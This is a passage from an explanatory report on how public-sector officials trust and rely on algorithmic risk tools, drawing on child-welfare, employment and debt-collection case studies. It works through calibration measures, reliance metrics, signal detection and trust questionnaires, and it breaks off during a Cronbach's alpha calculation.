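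Employment counsellors are also accountable to their clients. In Estonia, the OTT system predicts whether a client will find a job within 180 days and lists the factors behind the prediction. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop with two employment consultants and three case managers from the same department, all of whom used OTT. The five generally trusted OTT but rarely used its output when talking to clients. One said that a prediction she could not explain "won't make a good impression on my client". Accountability to the client reduced her reliance on a system she trusted, the reverse of the situation in Allegheny.

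In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) studied how counsellors in a public employment service used a risk score to assign help, and analysed that use in terms of detachment from the decision and attachment to it. Counting overrides plausibly encourages detachment, since an official who follows the score can point to it if the case goes wrong, while sitting opposite the client encourages attachment.

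### Freedom to override

The Estonian consultants felt they had little control over how OTT reached its predictions but a lot over what they did with them. The prediction was only a suggestion, and they chose what to tell the client. One of them saw no problem with the system's fairness because "we decide how to use it".

This freedom to reject predictions makes a wrong one less threatening, so an official can accept a system without being sure of its accuracy. Weitz and colleagues conclude that trust remains high as long as users have such control. A study of five people with no comparison group cannot establish that, and the consultants also trusted OTT because it usually agreed with them and because they trusted its developers. The Dutch police officers similarly preferred advice that agreed with their own judgment. A consultant who is confident that she can always reject a prediction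 may also feel less need to check whether the system is fair.

A much larger Australian case also links discretion to acceptance. Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the state of New South Wales, can issue orders to take unpaid debts directly from people's bank accounts. After it automated this process, the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% succeeded, and the process did not account for whether debtors were vulnerable. After complaints, the state ombudsman investigated and found that removing human judgement altogether was unlawful.

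In 2018, the agency introduced a model that uses more than 20 attributes to compare debtors with people already known to be vulnerable. The system exempts likely matches from automatic collection, and a caseworker contacts them and can offer alternatives to payment. The state government later presented the system as a model of trustworthy AI. Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, attribute its acceptance to six approaches, including human discretion, honesty and rigorous testing. They contrast each with Robodebt, a widely distrusted federal system that issued debt notices automatically.

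The two systems differed in the consequences of their errors as well as in discretion. If the Revenue NSW model wrongly flags someone as vulnerable, a caseworker makes an unnecessary call and the state collects its money later. A wrong Robodebt notice demanded money from someone who did not owe it. People may more easily accept a model whose false alarms usually lead to leniency, whether or not a caseworker is involved. Smith and colleagues also chose the Revenue NSW case because it had been well received, from a set of eight cases with more than 100 interviews in total. Their interviewees included developers, agency leaders, the responsible minister and outside regulators, so the study provides better evidence about acceptance across government than about a caseworker's trust in a particular prediction.

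### Training and knowledge the model lacks

Officials often have information about a case that the model lacks. In one Allegheny case, the score was high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In other cases, screeners suspected that separated parents were reporting each other during a dispute, and each report raises the score. Workers also overruled a low score because a relative who worried them was visiting the child, and the tool could not take the visits into account.

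Such knowledge can make trust better informed by helping officials recognise which scores to doubt. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) provides some support from actual decisions. A technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to show some wrong scores, and workers detected and overrode many of the resulting errors. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) likewise found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable information of their own.

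Officials have to know what a model includes to correct for what it leaves out. The designers and administrators of the Allegheny tool withheld those details so that workers could not manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers then investigated the tool themselves by betting on what a score would be, or by running a case with and without a particular relative and comparing the results.

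The screeners' conclusions were partly right. Many believed that repeated reports raise the score, and they do. They also believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. That is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lower the score. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect, then watched the score rise after new allegations were added. A screener who thinks the score ignores the allegation might count a serious one twice, by adding her own concern about it to a score that already reflects it.

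Unexplained changes also damaged trust directly. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this led some workers to see the tool as unreliable. Another worker compared using it to religious faith.

In Colorado, workers knew the model's inputs, which did not include the current allegation. They could treat the score as a summary of the family's history and weigh the new report separately. Their training included cases where the score and the new report differed. For example, a child with no history might have a low score, but state law requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool probably made better decisions than those based on the score alone would have been. This is the strongest sign in these studies that a workplace can help officials use a score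 selectively, although the trial did not vary the training.

Training can also raise officials' trust without making it better calibrated. By the end of the Estonian workshop, one consultant said she understood better how OTT supported her and thought she would use it more, but the workshop had given her no new evidence on how often OTT's predictions came true.

### Time per case

Time pressure makes following the score more attractive. One Allegheny screener said they usually followed it more closely "if you're in a hurry". Workers also found it tedious to justify overrides in writing, so agreeing with the score saved effort even when they had doubts. Like fear of blame, time pressure can increase reliance without changing trust.

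The Estonian consultants see six to eight clients a day, so they designed their ideal explanations as short texts in a pop-up window that they could open when needed and copy into a client's action plan with one click. They did not want more graphics. With this design, consultants would leave many explanations unopened, and a researcher who counted clicks could easily mistake this for distrust.

A tool can also free up time for scrutiny. Colorado teams had only minutes for each report, and the score condensed family records they would otherwise have had to piece together. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers spent less effort searching the family's history and more interpreting the new allegation in light of it.

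Such help is more useful for some parts of a decision than for others. In *Automate, Assist, Avoid* (2026), caseworkers at a Finnish public institution broke down their decision-making process to identify the sub-tasks in which language models could assist. A caseworker might be happy for a model to find the relevant rule but not to judge whether a claimant's account is credible. If a survey asked her how much she trusts "the AI", her answer would mix these two attitudes.

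### Feedback on outcomes and from officials

Officials who never learn how their cases turned out can judge a system only by whether it seems sensible to them. Feedback on outcomes could make their trust better informed, but it is hard to provide well. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports how 12 of the workers responded to design ideas during the same visits to Allegheny, though not every worker saw every idea. Four of the six who discussed feedback on their own past decisions expected it to be at least somewhat helpful. The other two did not, and feared that management would use it to monitor them.

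Workers also questioned what would count as a correct decision. Removing a child from home is usually a bad outcome, but it can be right if the danger is severe. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement increases the risk the tool predicts, because only the agency can remove children. Over two years, a family's situation can also change in ways nobody could foresee, and one supervisor suggested counting only outcomes within 90 days. If the feedback rewarded workers for predicting removals, it might teach them to agree with the tool without making them better at recognising children in immediate danger.

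Feedback from officials to developers can also affect trust. The Allegheny tool has a field for comments, but workers said that the replies, when any came, tended to explain why the score was right. Some workers stopped commenting. Workers also believed that they now disagreed with the tool less often. In the office's records, this would look like growing trust, but workers thought it was partly because they no longer expected their objections to change anything.

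### What managers and colleagues say

People often trust a system because they trust someone who built or endorsed it. The Estonian consultants trusted OTT's developers and assumed that they had made it fair. This can be reasonable for people who cannot inspect a model themselves, but their trust is then only as well informed as the people they rely on.

Management's support for an AI tool is a weak guide to the tool's quality. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration even when AI tools fail* describes nearly a year and a half of fieldwork on a language-model tool for claims specialists, who have to work with scattered and constantly changing guidance. Such projects can continue despite poor performance, amid optimism about AI and political pressure to adopt it. A specialist who concludes that the tool is good because her agency keeps investing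 in it could be mistaken.

Leaders and staff can also see the same system very differently. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* presents the Allegheny tool as a successful deployment and partly credits agency leadership. The centre developed the similar Colorado tool, so it is not a neutral observer. Allegheny staff described replies to their criticism as dismissive or even hostile. The county put the tool into daily use without winning over the staff who used it.

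Colleagues also affect how much officials trust a tool. Allegheny workers sat close together and discussed puzzling scores, which spread useful observations and probably some of the mistaken theories. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed. The newer workers may have trusted the tool more, known fewer reasons to doubt it, or felt less able to disagree. Decision records alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

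### When an official ignores an explanation

Officials may ignore an explanation for reasons other than distrust. Some workers in the Allegheny design interviews would have ignored a display of the score's uncertainty because they distrusted the tool for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. But one supervisor dismissed a proposed warning that a report named no perpetrator, saying "I don't need [the tool] to tell me," because anyone who had read the report would already know.

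Other officials cannot act on the explanations they read. OTT listed the factors behind each prediction, but the Estonian consultants did not know in detail what these meant or how to advise clients about them. They wanted it to suggest actions too, such as getting a driving licence if lacking one reduced a client's chances. In Allegheny, a supervisor who learned that a score of 19 was based on a father's old conviction would still face the paperwork and the monthly count of overrides. Rajiv (2023), in *Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm*, interviewed 16 managers, data scientists and subject experts at two Dutch national agencies and found many AI systems that were technically finished but not in use. Rajiv argues that explanations may not be able to fix some of the obstacles.

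An official may also reject the reasoning behind a type of explanation. Six of nine Allegheny workers thought seeing the outcomes of similar past cases would be at least somewhat useful, but one supervisor objected: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." A more accurate search for similar cases would not have satisfied this supervisor.

Researchers can distinguish these situations by asking the official about a specific case soon after the decision. They need to know whether she read the explanation, whether it contained anything new to her, whether she believed it, and what she could have done differently because of it. If she already knew everything in it, the explanation should be shortened or removed. If she had no power to act on it, a better explanation would not help, and the agency would have to change its rules.

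### What interviews add to trust ratings

One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed the screener's recommendations. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from screening a case out to screening it in after seeing a high score that was still below the level for mandatory screen-in. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained. The screener might well have given the score a low trust rating, while the decision record would have shown agreement with it. The researchers had to watch and ask to learn that the screener felt obliged to follow the score.

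Interviews can also reveal causes that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire, such as the monthly override meetings. Interviews are more convincing when researchers have watched the work first. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers observed meetings at a child welfare agency and then interviewed 20 people, including caseworkers, supervisors and programme directors, about particular reactions the researchers had seen. Asking about observed reactions makes it harder for interviewees to describe only how they think they ought to work.

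Even so, researchers cannot tell from 13 workers in one office how common a view is among officials, and the workers' own accounts cannot prove that the override meetings caused them to agree more often. Interviews also cannot establish whether anyone's trust is calibrated. The Estonian consultants considered OTT accurate largely because it agreed with them. Researchers would need OTT's predictions and a record of which clients had found work within 180 days to check whether the consultants were right.

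## How to calculate whether trust is calibrated

Researchers who have a system's predictions and the outcomes for the same people can check calibration at two levels. Across systems, officials' trust is calibrated if they trust a better system more than a worse one. Across cases, it is calibrated if they trust a single system more when it is right than when it is wrong. Counsellors could pass the first test and fail the second if they rightly trust a new model more than the one it replaced, but trust all of the new model's predictions equally.

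In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) applied the first test to online participants, who had to imagine choosing image-recognition software for a company. One model was 99% accurate in testing and 80% accurate in validation, and the other was 95% and 90% accurate. The researchers expected participants with calibrated trust to prefer the second model, because the first model's large drop in accuracy suggests that it had memorised its data.

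A comparison like this needs two systems of different quality, and an office may have only one. It also checks only which system officials trust more, so officials who trust both far too much still pass if they trust the better one more. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Trust is the Same* that calibration is harder to evaluate for a single system of constant quality. Researchers usually look at whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

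### One hundred predictions, with and without explanations

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 jobseekers will still be out of work in a year, and 75 of its predictions are correct. One group of officials sees only the predictions. They follow 57 of the 75 correct predictions and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, and rate their trust at 4.6 out of 7 on average. A second group sees the same predictions with explanations. They follow 66 of the correct predictions and 18 of the wrong ones, and rate their trust at 5.4 on average.

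| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Predictions followed ÷ all predictions | 67% | 84% |
| Accuracy | (Right ones followed + wrong ones rejected) ÷ all predictions | 72% | 73% |
| Underreliance | Right ones rejected ÷ all right ones | 18 of 75 = 24% | 9 of 75 = 12% |
| Overreliance | Wrong ones followed ÷ all wrong ones | 10 of 25 = 40% | 18 of 25 = 72% |
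| Gap | Share of right ones followed − share of wrong ones followed | 76 − 40 = 36 points | 88 − 72 = 16 points |

With explanations, officials trust the model more, agree with it more and make slightly more correct decisions, but they are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They followed nine more right predictions and eight more wrong ones. Because right predictions are three times as common as wrong ones, officials who accepted a few more at random would have done better. To measure this directly, subtract the percentage of wrong predictions an official follows from the percentage of right ones. The gap is 100 points for an official who follows every right prediction and no wrong ones, and zero for one who cannot tell them apart.

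Accuracy hides this because it can rise through agreement alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a formula for the accuracy to expect from people who cannot distinguish right advice from wrong:

expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

A is the agreement rate and p is the AI's accuracy. With p at 0.75, the formula gives an accuracy of 58.5% for an agreement rate of 67%, and 67% for a rate of 84%. More agreement should have added 8.5 points to the officials' accuracy, but it added only one point because they became worse at choosing which predictions to follow. Both groups would have been more accurate (75%) if they had followed every prediction.

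Real experiments can produce a milder version of this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 online participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only the advice. Others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical details, with a written explanation of each. The extra information raised participants' accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%. They followed more of the right advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but also more of the wrong advice (64.6%, up from 56.2%), so the gap between the two rates hardly changed, going from about 12 points to 13. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, the increase in agreement with the AI accounts for 4.6 points of the 5.1-point gain in accuracy.

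Studies define "overreliance" differently, so readers need to check the definition before comparing figures. Mishra and colleagues report how often people followed wrong advice as a share of all decisions, which would make the figure for the first group of officials 10% instead of 40%. Schoeffer and colleagues generally use the word when people agree with the AI more often than the AI is correct. By that definition, the first group underrelies, because it agrees with the AI 67% of the time and the AI is correct 75% of the time, while the second group overrelies.

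The accuracy formula also assumes only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. A caseworker choosing among five benefits may reject the AI's wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people who sort images into 1,000 categories and always know whether the AI is right. One is 80% accurate alone, the other is 50% accurate, and the AI is right 10% of the time. With the AI, they are 82% and 55% accurate, though both rely on it almost perfectly.

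### Including the official's first decision

Some of the wrong predictions that officials followed may have matched what they already thought. Researchers check this by asking officials to decide before they see the prediction. Suppose that each group, deciding alone, judges 65 of the 100 jobseekers correctly: 45 of the 75 whom the model gets right, and 20 of the 25 whom it gets wrong. Each group therefore disagrees with the model in 50 cases. Suppose also that nobody changes a decision that matches the prediction.

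| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 17 of 50 = 34% | 34 of 50 = 68% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the official was wrong and the AI right | 12 of 30 = 40% | 21 of 30 = 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right decisions kept ÷ cases where the official was right and the AI wrong | 15 of 20 = 75% | 7 of 20 = 35% |

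The last two measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). They count only cases where an official's first decision differs from the AI's advice, because only these can show reliance on the advice. In the first group, officials followed 10 wrong predictions but had already made the same mistake in five of those cases, so only the other five predictions misled them.

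Both measures are needed because someone who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while someone who never switches scores the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. Reporting only the first result would have made the examples look entirely beneficial.

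If people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the two percentages add up to 100. The further the sum exceeds 100, the better people distinguish right advice from wrong. In the example, the sum falls from 115 to 105.

This sum helps interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance changed little (71.9% to 69.5%). The researchers conclude that even participants without explanations could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to 28% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice, so they were apparently just reluctant to switch. With explanations, the sum rose from 101.5 to 108.4, which suggests that participants became modestly better at telling right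 advice from wrong.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, count the same switches in a way that is easier to explain to a manager. A consultation is positive if the official changes a wrong first decision to a right one, and negative if the official changes a right decision to a wrong one. Without explanations, the officials have 12 positive and 5 negative consultations, which raises their correct decisions from 65 to 72. With explanations, they have 21 positive and 13 negative consultations, which raises their correct decisions from 65 to 73.

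Definitions of the switch rate vary too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes it as how often people change their decision after seeing advice. Calculated over all 100 cases, the first group's rate would be 17% instead of 34%.

Asking for a first decision can also affect the final one. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real decisions don't involve giving one before seeing the AI's prediction. Spillner and colleagues had 300 online participants predict whether students would drop out, and found that asking for a first decision increased overreliance. If officials normally see the AI's prediction at once, researchers may have to do without the switch rate or collect first decisions from a separate group.

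### Sensitivity and leniency

A weakness of the gap is that it shrinks when people follow nearly everything the AI says, even if they recognise errors as well as before. Signal detection theory separates people's ability to recognise errors from their overall tendency to follow the AI.

We can model an official as finding each prediction more or less convincing and following those that pass some threshold. Correct predictions are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are more convincing than some correct ones. Her sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the average convincingness of correct and wrong predictions in standard deviations, as in the general definition in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). If d′ is zero, she cannot tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

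d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without explanations, d′ is 0.71 − (−0.25), or about 0.96. With them, it is 1.17 − 0.58, or about 0.59.

The threshold has its own measure, the criterion c:

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

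A negative c means that a person tends to accept advice regardless of its quality (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026). In the example, c fell from −0.23 to −0.88, so the officials became much more lenient as well as less sensitive.

The formulas can show how much each change mattered. If the second group had kept a d′ of 0.96 while following 88% of right predictions, they would have followed about 59% of the wrong ones. Greater leniency therefore explains the rise in overreliance from 40% to 59%, and weaker sensitivity explains the further rise to 72%.

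*Beyond AI advice* reports that leniency, or accepting more advice, improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, as it is here (75% against 65%). With a d′ of 0.96, officials could be right about 77% of the time by following about 95% of right predictions and 75% of wrong ones. With a d′ of 0.59, they could barely beat the 75% they would get by following every prediction. The explanations led officials to accept more advice, which was reasonable, but they also removed almost all the benefit of having an official check it.

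The best threshold also depends on the consequences of mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. When someone follows all or none of the wrong advice, d′ becomes infinite. The paper corrects for this by adding one half to the number followed and one to the total, so 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

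These measures are precise only when participants see plenty of wrong advice. If the 200 decisions in the example were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap would run from a fall of 49 points to a rise of 9, so the apparent harm could be due to chance. Researchers often include extra wrong advice for this reason. Schemmer and colleagues had a model with 86% accuracy but showed participants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. This makes errors easier to study, but participants then judge advice that is much less accurate than the real model's.

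### Testing trust ratings case by case

The measures so far describe behaviour, but researchers can test ratings in much the same way, as long as officials rate each prediction before they learn the outcome. Spillner et al. and Schemmer et al. both used a single rating at the end of a session, which cannot show whether people trusted right advice more than wrong advice.

The simplest test compares average ratings. The averages of 4.6 and 5.4 in the example could break down as follows.

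| Average trust (1 to 7) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Wrong predictions | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Explanations raised trust in right predictions by 0.6 points and in wrong ones by 1.4, so calibration across cases worsened. The overall averages could not have shown this, because they would have been the same if trust in both kinds of prediction had risen by 0.8 points.

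A regression can express the same comparison:

rating = 3.7 + 1.2 × right + 1.4 × explained − 0.8 × (right × explained)

"Right" and "explained" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The last coefficient tests whether explanations changed calibration, and a positive value would mean they improved it. Mishra and colleagues ran the equivalent test on behaviour and found that the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.40). In a real study, the model must also account for each official rating many cases.

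Researchers can also group predictions by trust rating and calculate how often the predictions in each group were right. If 85% of the predictions that a counsellor rates 6 or 7 are right, compared with 50% of those she rates 3 or lower, her ratings give useful information about which predictions are right. They give no such information if 75% are right at every level of trust.

### Why 5 out of 7 is not 75%

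The ratings can't be compared directly with the model's accuracy, even when converted to percentages, because they aren't probabilities. Five out of seven is 71%, which looks close to 75%, but the scale starts at 1, so a rating of 5 is two-thirds of the way along it, or 67%. The step from 4 to 5 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7, and one official's 5 may be another's 6.

Trust questions also cover more than accuracy. One of Schemmer and colleagues' four items was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Researchers can tell whether ratings on such an item rise and fall with accuracy, but not what rating an AI with 75% accuracy should get. Newen and colleagues call it "practically unattainable" to verify that trust matches trustworthiness exactly, so they compared two models instead.

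The rise from 4.6 to 5.4 is therefore ambiguous. The model was equally accurate for both groups, so its accuracy cannot explain the increase. Officials without explanations might have trusted it too little, or those with explanations might have trusted it too much.

Researchers can avoid the problem of units by asking officials for the probability that a prediction is right. They can then check whether about 70% of the predictions that officials give a 70% chance are right. This measures officials' beliefs about accuracy, which are only one source of trust. If 75% of all the predictions are right, an official who answers "75%" every time would also pass this check, so researchers still need to compare officials' answers for right and wrong predictions.

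### Cases without a known outcome

All these calculations require knowing which predictions were right. The robbers in the Dutch police experiment were fictional, so there were no actual escape routes to check the predictions against. Researchers could use real robberies instead, but they would mostly know the routes of robbers who were caught, and those who got away may have taken different ones.

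An official's decision often determines whether anyone learns if the AI was right. If an inspector rejects a prediction that a home contains lead, nobody tests the home. The agency can then calculate how many of the predictions inspectors followed were right, but not how many correct predictions they rejected, so it cannot calculate underreliance. Testing a random sample of the homes where inspectors rejected the prediction would let the agency estimate it.

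When the true outcome is unknown, a panel of experts can provide the standard instead. Mishra and colleagues asked three automotive experts to judge each car's price without seeing the AI's advice. Trust is then measured against what the experts agree on, including any mistakes they share. If experienced police officers judged the escape routes, an officer who shared their misconceptions would appear to have well-calibrated trust.

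### Decisions that change the outcome

Even a recorded outcome can mislead if the official's decision influenced it. Suppose the first group of officials gives coaching to jobseekers with a high-risk prediction, and eight of them find work who would otherwise have stayed unemployed. Those eight predictions were right but now count as wrong in the records. The officials seem to have followed 49 of 67 right predictions and 18 of 33 wrong ones, so the success of the coaching makes them look poorly calibrated by cutting the gap between the two rates from 36 points to about 19.

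The opposite can happen in policing, where excessive trust may look calibrated. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) describes research on feedback loops that repeatedly send police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of actual crime rates. If officers record more crime wherever they patrol, following a prediction helps to make it look right.

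Researchers can avoid the first problem by showing officials old cases that their decisions can no longer affect. Spillner and colleagues used records of students who had already graduated or dropped out. This doesn't remove the influence of earlier decisions, such as giving a student extra support. For an employment service, jobseekers who registered when no coaching was available would provide a cleaner test.

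### Goals that accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but agencies usually consider some mistakes worse than others. Suppose each of the 100 predictions was that a report of child abuse needed no investigation. Following a wrong prediction would leave a child in danger, while rejecting a right one would lead to an unnecessary visit. Without explanations, officials would miss 10 children in danger and make 18 unnecessary visits; with explanations, they would miss 18 and make 9. Explanations would raise accuracy by one percentage point, but few agencies would want to leave 8 more children in danger to avoid 9 unnecessary visits.

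Researchers can weight the two kinds of mistake by asking the agency in advance how many unnecessary visits it would accept to avoid missing one child. Other goals, such as fairness, are harder to include. An officer may decline to send another patrol to a heavily policed neighbourhood because it would be unfair, even though she expects the prediction to be right. The formulas would count this as underreliance, although she may trust the prediction completely. Calculating the measures separately for each neighbourhood would reveal the pattern, and asking her why she declined would show that distrust was not the reason.

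### Rejecting advice that later proves correct

An official can also make a good decision and be unlucky. The counsellor had a good reason to doubt the model's 71%, because she knew that the warehouse worker had spent nine months nursing his mother. If he is still out of work a year later, the counsellor's decision still counts as underreliance.

Fok and Weld call this way of judging "outcome-graded". Their example is two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice counts as appropriate in only one case, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, under which people should accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would.

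To apply this standard, we have to estimate how well the AI and the official each do in cases of that kind. Suppose the model is right about only 4 in 10 jobseekers whose records count caring as unemployment. A counsellor who rejects all ten predictions would then be right about six jobseekers, so rejecting them is the better strategy, although outcome grading would count four of the rejections as mistakes. The estimate also depends on what the official knows. A counsellor who knows only the model's overall record would be right to follow it for these jobseekers too.

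Strategy grading therefore needs many similar cases and a record of what officials knew about each. Without these, researchers can still compare the gap or d′ between groups of officials who see the same cases with and without explanations. Bad luck lowers both groups' scores without favouring either. Because of it, even excellent officials will fall well short of a 100-point gap when they predict something as uncertain as whether a person will find work.

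## Rating scales for trust and how well they work

The averages of 4.6 and 5.4 for the officials who judged 100 predictions could each come from one question or from a dozen. Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust in AI, and Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use them. But researchers have not settled on one questionnaire. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology, plus a great many single questions. A score therefore means little to readers unless they know which questions produced it and what people were judging.

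### From answers to a score

An item is a single statement or question, and the response points are the possible answers. The most widely used questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems, has five items that express distrust and seven that express trust. Each is answered from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The counsellor who saw the 71% prediction might fill it in as follows.

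| Item (shortened) | Group | Answer | Value in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is deceptive | Distrust | 2 | 6 |
| It is underhanded | Distrust | 1 | 7 |
| I am suspicious of it | Distrust | 3 | 5 |
| I am wary of it | Distrust | 5 | 3 |
| It will do harm | Distrust | 4 | 4 |
| I am confident in it | Trust | 5 | 5 |
| It provides security | Trust | 4 | 4 |
| It has integrity | Trust | 4 | 4 |
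| It is dependable | Trust | 5 | 5 |
| It is reliable | Trust | 5 | 5 |
| I can trust it | Trust | 5 | 5 |
| I am familiar with it | Trust | 7 | 7 |

Reverse scoring subtracts each distrust answer from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust. The overall score is the mean of the last column, 60 ÷ 12 = 5.0. Some researchers score the trust and distrust items separately, as two subscales. They leave the distrust answers unreversed and would report 5.0 for trust and 3.0 for distrust.

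With the last item included, the mean can reflect familiarity as well as trust. The counsellor is very familiar with the software because her job requires her to use it every day. Without the last item, her trust score would be 4.7.

### What each questionnaire asks people to rate

Jian's 12 items are about the system as a whole. McGrath and colleagues selected three of them as a short form: being confident in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. The short form is useful when people have to answer repeatedly. A counsellor who rated 20 predictions would answer 60 questions with the short form and 240 with the full scale, although the researchers would first have to reword the items to refer to a single prediction.

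*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) includes two scales. The trust scale has eight items about the system, some taken from Jian's scale, with answers from 1 to 5. One item, about being wary of the AI, is reverse-scored. The explanation satisfaction scale is the best-known questionnaire about the explanation itself. Its seven items, also with five response points, cover matters such as whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for the person's goals.

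Satisfaction with an explanation differs from trust in it. None of the seven items covers whether the explanation is true to the model, so the sentence about the warehouse worker's "outdated skills" could get top marks even if the model has no information about skills. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people can feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is patchy or wrong. They also offer a checklist of explanation quality, intended for researchers who did not create the explanation.

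The wording also fits many government systems poorly. Six of the seven items refer to how the tool works, which suits a global explanation, but the counsellor sees a local one. She might understand why this man's rating is high and still disagree with a statement that she knows how the tool works. Researchers would have to reword the items and check that the new version is still sound.

Two older questionnaires are longer because they divide trust into parts. Körber's 2019 questionnaire has 19 items in six groups, including the system's competence and predictability, the intentions of its developers, and the person's general readiness to trust machines. It would suit the Estonian consultants, who trusted OTT partly because they trusted the people who made it, but that reason would be lost in a single mean over all 19 items. Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire has 25 items, five each for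 reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Faith includes believing advice without being sure it is correct, so a high score for it might be a warning sign in an official.

Selten and colleagues had Dutch police officers rate five items about the recommendation, which is more closely tied to the officers' decision than the system as a whole. A single question, often answered on a slider from 0 to 100, can be about anything the researcher names. Scharowski and colleagues advise against measuring trust with single questions, because researchers have usually not tested them and often use them in only one study.

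| Questionnaire | Items | What people rate | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | The system | One mean, or one each for trust and distrust |
| Short form by McGrath and colleagues | 3 | The system | Mean |
| Trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | The system | Mean after reversing one item |
| Explanation satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues | 7 | The explanation | Mean |
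| Körber | 19 | The system, its developers and the person's own readiness to trust | Mean of each group |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | The system | Mean of each group |
| Selten and colleagues | 5 | The recommendation | Mean |
| Single question | 1 | Whatever the question names | The answer itself |

Researchers who want to know what an explanation changed need at least two kinds of questionnaire. Newen and colleagues, for example, gave their online participants the explanation satisfaction scale and items from a trust scale, so they could check separately whether a visual explanation made people more satisfied and whether it made them trust the model more. A third kind measures how transparent a technology seems, as in Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach's *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*.

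### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results. One way to check is to ask the same people twice, but studies of trust scales usually report internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to the different items go together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

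Here k is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, high answers on some cancel out low answers on others. The variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who answer high on one item also answer high on the rest, totals spread out much more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers commonly call a value above 0.80 good.

A high alpha does not show that all the items measure the same thing. Suppose that Jian's seven trust items correlate at 0.7 with each other, as do the five distrust items, but that a trust item and a reversed distrust item correlate at only 0.3. Give each item a variance of 1. Twelve items make 66 pairs, of which 31 are within a group and 35 are across groups. The variance of the total is

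12 + 2 × (31 × 0.7 + 35 × 0.3) = 76.4

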